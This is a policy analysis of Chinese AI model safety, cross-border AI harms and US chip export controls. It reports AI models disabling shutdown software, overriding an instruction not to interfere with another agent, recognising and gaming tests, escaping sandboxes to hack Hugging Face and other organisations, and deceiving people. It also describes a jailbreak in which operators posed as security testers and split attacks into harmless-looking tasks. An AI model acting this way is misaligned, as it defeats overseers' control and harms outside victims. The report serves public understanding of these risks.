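Refusal tests show whether a model will help a malicious person, but not what it might do against its own user's wishes. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, has gathered some evidence on the latter. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek.

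The DeepSeek model was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and dangerous tools, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

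The drop to 2% is encouraging because an operator can easily add an instruction to allow shutdown, though it is less reassuring that the model needed one. And in the memory test, an explicit rule didn't always work during a long task.

Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the findings reflected problems common to large models, not a fault specific to DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but there is good reason to believe him, because American models have misbehaved too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

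V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within months. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would, or worse if it treats the situation as fiction in which breaking the rules does no harm. The 39% is therefore an uncertain guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

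Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Open release may not make a model misbehave more often, since publishing the weights doesn't alter them. But they overlook the difficulty of withdrawing an open-weight model that starts to act dangerously. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it everywhere, whereas every operator of an open-weight model would have to decide to stop using it.

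### The gap in biological testing

Tests of Chinese models provide the least evidence about biological weapons, where a safeguard failure could be worst. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. FAR.AI found that V4 Pro remained good at biology after a jailbreak, which makes wrong answers from that model less likely. Neither test shows that either model would help someone make a pathogen.

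Older results suggest Chinese models have at least some of the relevant knowledge. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the Center for a New American Security, says DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6%. R1 dates from January 2025, so current models probably know more. But an exam can't measure how much practical skill a novice could learn from a chatbot.

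Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 update left out biology, which its first report had covered. A more informative study would give two groups of beginners harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous work. Only one group would use a current Chinese model with its safeguards removed, and the study would compare how far each group got.

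## How an unsafe model harms other states, and what recorded incidents show

A model with weak safeguards can harm people in another country in four main ways:

1. Criminals or militants download its weights and use them in an attack.
2. The government of the country that built it uses it for espionage or war.
3. Agents running on it get into foreign computers without permission.
4. People abroad rely on it without knowing that it has a flaw.

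Safety policy in the developer's country affects some of these harms more than others. Testing rules can make a runaway agent less likely, but they won't stop an intelligence service from deliberately using a model to cause harm.

### Criminals using downloaded weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone can copy them onto their own or rented chips and use a jailbreak or retraining to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. They can then connect it to ordinary hacking tools and attack targets in any country. Making a biological weapon would be much harder, because militants would also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

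The developer's government has to take almost all of its precautions against an open-weight model before the weights are released, because no government can block their distribution once thousands of people have copied them. It can still restrict a closed model after release. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

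A developer can also weaken a model's dangerous skills before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. It removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice tasks, then compared the result with a similar version trained without the filtering. Each task in the test gives a model the source code of a flawed program, a short hint and up to three attempts to build a working attack (Antipov, 2026, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*). The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the filtered version on 81%, and Kimi K3, released three months earlier, on 33.3%.

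Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Nobody outside Moonshot had checked these figures.

Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This limit is relative to other models, so it allows Moonshot to release a high-risk model as long as somebody else already has a more dangerous one.

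There is little public evidence so far that criminals have used downloaded Chinese weights in attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, which shows interest but not an attack.

The most detailed public account of an attacker using a Chinese model comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session in May 2026, the agent looked up known software flaws, downloaded published attack code and searched the internet for vulnerable machines. When its first attempt failed, it independently switched to a more promising software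 target. It found about 25,000 Chinese systems running that software, sampled about 100 and identified three with vulnerable versions.

All of the agent's attacks failed because the targets' settings, such as a required login, blocked them. The hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations, ran commands on 11 systems and spent days attacking a Malaysian government body. Unit 42 learned of the attacks because the agent accidentally put the hacker's own files on the open internet.

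The hacker used DeepSeek's online service rather than a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek could have closed the account, and Beijing could have required the company to monitor for such use. OpenAI's systems refused some of the hacker's requests, and the company disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. Its low price may also have influenced the choice. The campaign continued despite OpenAI's refusals, as the weakest-link view of misuse predicts.

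The lack of cases involving downloaded weights is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using them. Developers receive no records from copies that others run privately, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used to help write a piece of malware. Hosted models therefore probably account for a smaller share of attacks than the public record suggests.

Other states can fix their software, arrest criminals within their reach and punish developers. Lawfare reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" over Moonshot's alleged distillation of American models. Similar threats might make a company more careful about its next release.

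### Governments using models for espionage or war

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and broke into a handful of its targets.

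The operators got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

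Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw while its human operator spent two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise more than 20 such attacks at once. But Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

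Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. Its report doesn't name the victims or include technical traces that would let outsiders confirm who was responsible. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and methods, describes GTG-1002 more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" group.

If Anthropic is right, Chinese state hackers chose an American model even though they had to deceive it and its developer could watch them. They probably chose it because it was better at the work. The campaign did not depend on weak safeguards in Chinese models. But as Chinese models improve, such groups have less reason to expose themselves to a foreign company, and foreign developers will detect fewer of their operations.

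Some hacking groups have already switched to Chinese models. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's network. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5's chief analyst said Western models were in high demand, but their safeguards took much more effort to get past. By August 2026 the firm had not recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

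TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Political tension or better detection may explain some of the recorded increase.

The Chinese military is also interested in domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that military tenders had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI to perform support tasks autonomously. Tenders and displays show what an army wants to buy, but they are weak evidence of what works in combat. An unreliable military model would endanger Chinese soldiers too, so Beijing has its own reasons to test such models carefully.

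The developer's government could prevent all such use, but in this case the government is the user. Safety rules for companies would not change that, since a state that wants an unrestricted model can order one or remove the safeguards itself. The rules might still slow down the state's contractors. The security firm CyCraft found a Chinese start-up with about ten employees that sold hacking tools to at least four groups, for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). The start-up used ChatGPT to help build a tool for decrypting stolen Signal messages. A company that small probably depends on publicly available models.

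Other states can threaten to retaliate, as they do with ordinary espionage. They can also defend their networks and keep foreign spies from using their own companies' models. Anthropic, for example, already bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services.

### Agents that act without permission

An AI agent can harm another country even if nobody wants it to. The agent may have learned to break rules if that was the easiest way to score well in training, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. The harm spreads if the agent can reach the internet and the system it attacks has a weakness.

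In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from other systems. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the agents got out through an internal tool for downloading software, which had internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had taken part. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system had attacked it but did not identify the source, and OpenAI confirmed the following week that the source was its agents.

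In September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. This is a clearer example of harm crossing a border than the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face is an American company. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) also mentions breaches involving Anthropic and Meta. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests that the company set up wrongly.

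The nearest Chinese cases are much milder:

| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Breached an Australian health portal | The Australian government |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic |
| Developers linked to Alibaba | Connected to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency | The developers |
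| Tencent | Tried to get round the anti-bot protections of a map service | Outside researchers, then Tencent |

The Tencent case came to light in October 2026. Swarmchasers, an informal research group, recorded 2,818 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud to get information from Amap, Alibaba's Chinese map service. The requests were for details such as which entrance people usually use at a zoo. Most attempts failed, and the group found no sign that the agents had broken through Amap's main protections.

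Tencent said it had been evaluating other companies' models and that its own had not caused the activity, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. It did not name those companies, so the models may not have been Chinese. The known target was in China.

In August the American company Frontier Security said Kimi K3 had escaped a British government test environment. Colville reports that the sandbox was misconfigured and let the model reach selected websites, and that it went straight to one of them, GitHub, where programmers share code. Anthropic's tests were also badly set up, but its models went on to break into real organisations.

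Chinese models have misbehaved in tests, so better behaviour probably doesn't explain why there is no Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tried to get past the limits set on them. In one simulated contest for business contracts, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84 to 88% of sessions, and American models did much the same. When an Alibaba team compared its latest model with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried most often to leave its sandbox in search of answers. The team didn't measure whether those attempts succeeded.

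Lower capability is a better explanation. In the browser-flaw test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, whereas the best American models often did. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to progress further before they encountered such cases. If he is right and Chinese models trail by four to seven months in cyber abilities, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could come from a Chinese model between November 2026 and February 2027.

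Secrecy also makes the Chinese record hard to trust. Chinese companies must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. American federal law doesn't generally require companies to tell the public either, though American companies have recently disclosed several incidents. DeepSeek, which has been fairly open by Chinese standards, admitted that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests, had reached GitHub despite a block and had brought down internal systems.

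The government can also limit what a willing company publishes. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said future findings would go through state databases.

Secrecy explains the lack of reports from inside China better than the lack of reports from abroad. A foreign victim doesn't need Beijing's permission to speak, and Hugging Face, for example, went public before OpenAI did. But a victim may not know whose agents attacked it, and the party responsible may never confirm its role. Thorbecke, in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, notes that loosely organised hobbyists have uncovered much of this behaviour, rather than the companies running the agents. Chinese models' lower capability therefore probably explains most of the difference, but this is uncertain while Chinese companies disclose so little.

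The developer's government can do more about runaway agents than about any of the other dangers. It can usually regulate the data centres where developers train and test agents, and it can require developers to limit the agents' internet access, monitor them and report escapes quickly. Other governments can protect their own systems and block suspicious traffic, but they can't switch off agents in a foreign data centre. They need someone there who will respond to a warning, and one purpose of the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September is to provide that contact.

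### Foreign users and hidden flaws

Chinese models are growing in popularity mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*. A company abroad might adopt one for these reasons and connect it to its email, customer records or software. If the model has a flaw, an attacker who knows about it can exploit it at every company that did the same.

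The flaw may be an accident, like the vulnerability to hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek-based agents. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases, but in about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A programmer in another country would have had no reason to expect it.

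Someone could also plant a flaw so that a model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. Open weights give users some protection, because they can test their own copy and keep their data on their own computers. But nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code, and a test will miss any trigger it doesn't include.

Beijing could require developers to look for flaws and warn foreign customers, but other governments would still have reason to doubt that it would reveal a flaw it had ordered. They can, however, ban a model from government networks, require independent tests before hospitals or power companies use it, or pay more for another model. This makes hidden flaws the easiest of the four dangers for other states to reduce without China's help.

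### Which states are exposed

Garfinkel and Heim wrote that careless Chinese policy could threaten the security of *all* other states. Any country with internet access could suffer from an open-weight model or a runaway agent, but the threat is very uneven, and which countries face most of it depends on its source.

Spies choose targets for political reasons, so Taiwan is especially exposed to espionage. Opportunistic criminals care more about who still runs old software. The hacker Unit 42 described had victims in three countries, and the agent's failed attacks all targeted Chinese systems. Poor countries with few security specialists may therefore be at greater risk than some of China's rivals, even if they have good relations with Beijing. Within each country, small, poorly defended organisations are the easiest targets, including for models like Kimi K3.

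China is exposed to American models in some of the same ways. American AI agents have caused the most serious known accidents, which could also have happened to victims in China. In September a senior official at China's internet regulator said that models escaping from tests showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", without naming the companies involved. Criminals can also use American open-weight models against Chinese targets. China is less exposed to hidden flaws in the best American closed models, because fewer Chinese businesses can use those models.

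The danger is therefore mutual. The accidents of 2026 support Garfinkel and Heim's warning about China at least as well when it is applied to the United States. This strengthens the case for rules that cover both countries and weakens any suggestion that China is the only important source of danger.

Better defence can prevent a lot of this harm. In Unit 42's case, fairly ordinary security settings stopped the DeepSeek agent. Defenders can also use AI, including Chinese AI. Fortune reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company turned to a Chinese open-source model because the safeguards on American models had hampered its defence. A government that banned Chinese models completely would lose this option.

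But defenders have to keep improving. If AI lets attackers try twice as many targets, the share of attacks that succeed must fall by half to keep the number of break-ins the same. Large software companies can probably improve their defenses that much, but a town council with one technician may not be able to.

The recorded harm so far is mostly stolen data and break-ins, which is serious but well short of a threat to every country's security. That larger threat is still mainly a forecast, and it is most plausible for biological weapons. An epidemic that began with a model's help could reach every country, including China, before anyone had a vaccine. Other governments can make that less likely on their own by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, and by watching for unusual outbreaks.

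## What export controls restrict and how long they delay China

Other states can also try to stop China from building dangerous models, or at least delay it. The United States adopted its export controls mainly to protect its military and technological lead and showed little concern about Chinese carelessness, but a delay could still help with safety. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and very few companies can make the best ones.

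### From lithography machine to model

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, so more transistors fit on each chip. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. The Dutch government has withheld the export licence, so no EUV machine has gone to China. Chinese factories therefore use older machines and print the same layer several times to get finer lines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

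The factory's logic chips do the calculations. A packaging company mounts them next to *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic chips busy. Manufacturers install the finished chips in servers, and developers train models in data centres that hold thousands of these servers. Running copies of a trained model also requires chips.

The controls restrict several links in this chain:

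| Link | Main suppliers outside China | Who restricts it | What China can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, and American and Japanese firms | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Older imported machines, Chinese tools |
| Logic chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | United States | SMIC, China's leading chip factory company |
| HBM | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (US) | United States | The Chinese company CXMT, stockpiles, smuggling |
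| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) | United States | Huawei, smuggling |
| Time in foreign data centres | Cloud companies in many countries | United States, since November 2026 | Data centres in China |

American export controls can apply to a factory in Taiwan because they cover foreign goods made with American technology. Controlling only one link in the chip supply chain would leave large gaps, and even the combined controls haven't kept all foreign components out of Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

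### Four years of rules

The first broad US controls, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data with each other more slowly. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Japan and the Netherlands also began to require licences to export more of their chipmaking equipment in 2023.

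Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to HBM and more equipment. The next month, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and packaging companies, which may not know who will end up with their chips.

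Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay chips for American customers, and that China would get no more than half as many units as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to keep out unauthorised remote users.

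The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that an H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported an estimate that three million H200s would advance China's computing capacity by at least two to three years. But reports in July 2026 described H200 shipments as "minimal", and in November Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* mentioned a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200.

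Chinese companies could still rent chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing time didn't count as an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Bureau reversed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

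A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, has a score of about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 chips because it counts newer ones that are more than twice as powerful.

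DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model in late 2024 used 2,048 chips roughly as fast as the H100 for about two months. With 750 such chips, the same run would take about five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 on rented chips without triggering the rule, but it would have far too little compute for a 2026 frontier model.

Data centres that share workloads count as one. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would work for running many copies of a finished model but poorly for training one large model.

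The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if a data centre changes how it uses them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider data-centre applications case by case, so the licence requirements are not flat bans on Chinese customers.

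The new rule may not last. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that existing law lets the Bureau regulate computing services, because the Bureau had asked Congress for a Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the rule came out. The government is also divided. The Bureau attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, resigned. President Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring him back.

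China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But on 24 November Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* treats this as a sign that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

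### How much compute China has

No outsider knows how much compute China has. The analysts behind ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* were confident that their total was right to within a factor of ten, and said they would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. Most estimates use the *H100-equivalent*, the computing power that one H100 has on paper:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
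|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 imports | about 220,000 | Up to the April 2025 ban |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Up to the end of 2025 |
| All chips in China | roughly 2 million | End of 2025 |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | 2026 |
| Huawei's output | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Nvidia's output, for comparison | 23 million | 2026 |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, discounting doubtful cases and allowing for undetected ones. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. By the combined estimate, smuggled chips would make up a third of China's compute, about as much compute as the American developer xAI owned.

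Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and journalists have questioned what happened to tens of thousands of chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, which affects its total more than anything else. Its central guess was 25%, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

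The amount China rents is even less certain. The range in the table comes from an online post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling. If that was roughly right, strict enforcement could threaten almost 40% of China's supply.

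China's domestic production can't soon replace the chips that export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their total computing power comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. One of its systems links 384, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72. But this doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

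The main bottleneck is memory. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year.

China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should have grown a lot by 2028. Nvidia would still have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced, it would reach only about 11%.

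SMIC's logic factories are less of a constraint on the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month with its advanced methods in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC fits only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area, which limits how powerful each chip can be.

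Chinese EUV machines would ease that limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. A factory also needs machines that run reliably and continuously, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have them until after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic instead, but the first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, also told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

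### Getting more from fewer chips

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from chips it doesn't have. The stronger model's developer has already used the compute to discover which ways of solving a problem work, so the copier can skip much of that search. Customs officers can't stop this, because the copier only needs accounts with that developer.

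The American company can try to detect and close those accounts, or show users less of its model's reasoning. According to Global Times, CNBC reported that efforts against distillation, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Even when nobody interferes, distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is far more useful for catching up than for overtaking. The developer also needs its own chips to train and run its model.

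More efficient training methods help a developer with few chips even if that developer copies nobody. DeepSeek, for example, designed V3 to use only a small part of the model on each piece of text, which saves a lot of calculation. Developers publish many such methods, and others can study them in open-weight models. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls tenfold every two years, as the estimates mentioned earlier suggest, efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year. Chip controls don't directly prevent these improvements, though a developer with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that lead to new methods.

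### Working out the delay

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a fixed amount of *effective compute*, which means the compute spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. An American developer has just reached that amount, and its Chinese rival has only 1/*k* as much. If the rival's effective compute multiplies by *g* every year, it reaches the dangerous level after *t* years, when *gᵗ* = *k*. The delay in years is therefore

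*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

If China has a tenth of the compute, *k* is 10. If its compute grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, *g* is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, and the delay is about 14 months. If stricter controls slow its compute growth to 1.3-fold a year, *g* falls to 3.9 and the delay rises to about 20 months. These inputs are illustrative, not forecasts.

The shortfall depends partly on American policy. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it exported no chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, the ratio would fall below 4. Using these ratios for *k* gives a rough idea of the stakes:

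| Shortfall (*k*) | Delay if China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 14 months | 20 months |
| 31 | 20 months | 30 months |

Each doubling of the shortfall adds four to six months to the delay, because a developer whose effective compute grows several-fold a year doubles it in about that time. If distillation halves the compute a Chinese developer needs, *k* falls from 10 to 5, and the 14-month delay shrinks to about 10 months.

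The measured lags of four to eight months are shorter than most of these delays. Putting them into the formula gives an effective shortfall of about 1.6- to 4-fold, far less than the 25-fold gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. One reason is that Chinese developers don't depend only on Huawei. A Chinese company can also put most of its chips into one large training run, while several competing American developers split their country's chips and must also serve far more customers. Distillation probably explains some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much.

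A delay in reaching a fixed level also differs from a lag behind a moving frontier. Suppose American effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and China's grows 3.9-fold, from an initial tenfold gap. China starts 14 months behind, is 20 months behind when it reaches today's American level, and is 25 months behind after three years. It would still reach that level in 20 months, even though the lag alone would make the controls look more effective every year. If today's American level is dangerous, falling further behind afterwards would not remove the danger.

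With the same growth rates, China would match the level American models reach a year from now about 26 months after they reach it. Because the gap is growing, the controls may delay a future Chinese model that could help a novice make a biological weapon for longer than they delay one with the hacking abilities American models already have.

### Do the controls work?

The formula supports Garfinkel and Heim's claim that outside constraints will probably only delay China. Even if China never got another chip, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make up for a tenfold shortfall in about 25 months. To prevent a Chinese high-risk model, the controls would also have to stop efficiency from improving, or make the shortfall too large for China to close before the gains ran out. Neither is likely, because China already has roughly two million H100-equivalents and American companies publish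 useful research.

Supporters of the controls reasonably reply that the delay could grow. Developers have kept increasing the compute they use, so a country that can't expand its supply falls further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls largely because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. It cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

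The outlook for Chinese hardware has worsened since 2025. In July of that year, Blablová and Rahman (2025) wrote in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Epoch AI, which published their article, now expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's by next year. If that's right and the controls hold, Chinese models should fall further behind too. They haven't clearly done so yet, but models released in 2026 may have depended heavily on chips bought, smuggled or rented in earlier years.

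The controls also limit how many copies of a model China can run. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, it could run roughly a twenty-fifth as many copies of the same model at the same speed. This limit matters if a government wants thousands of agents to search foreign networks for weaknesses or speed up its AI research, but much less if a criminal needs only one copy. It doesn't affect people in other countries who download a Chinese open-weight model, because they run it on their own chips.

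Opponents argue that the controls push China to become self-sufficient. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. He has a point, because a company that can't rely on Nvidia has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei can spend the extra revenue on research. Over ten years, the controls might help create a rival industry that Washington couldn't influence.

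For the next few years, though, Huawei can't make enough chips, and more demand won't increase its supply of memory. The Institute for Progress wrote that Huawei didn't plan a chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again, which suggests that China wanted self-sufficiency whether or not it could buy from Nvidia. The controls probably strengthened that aim, but China would still pursue it if they were lifted.

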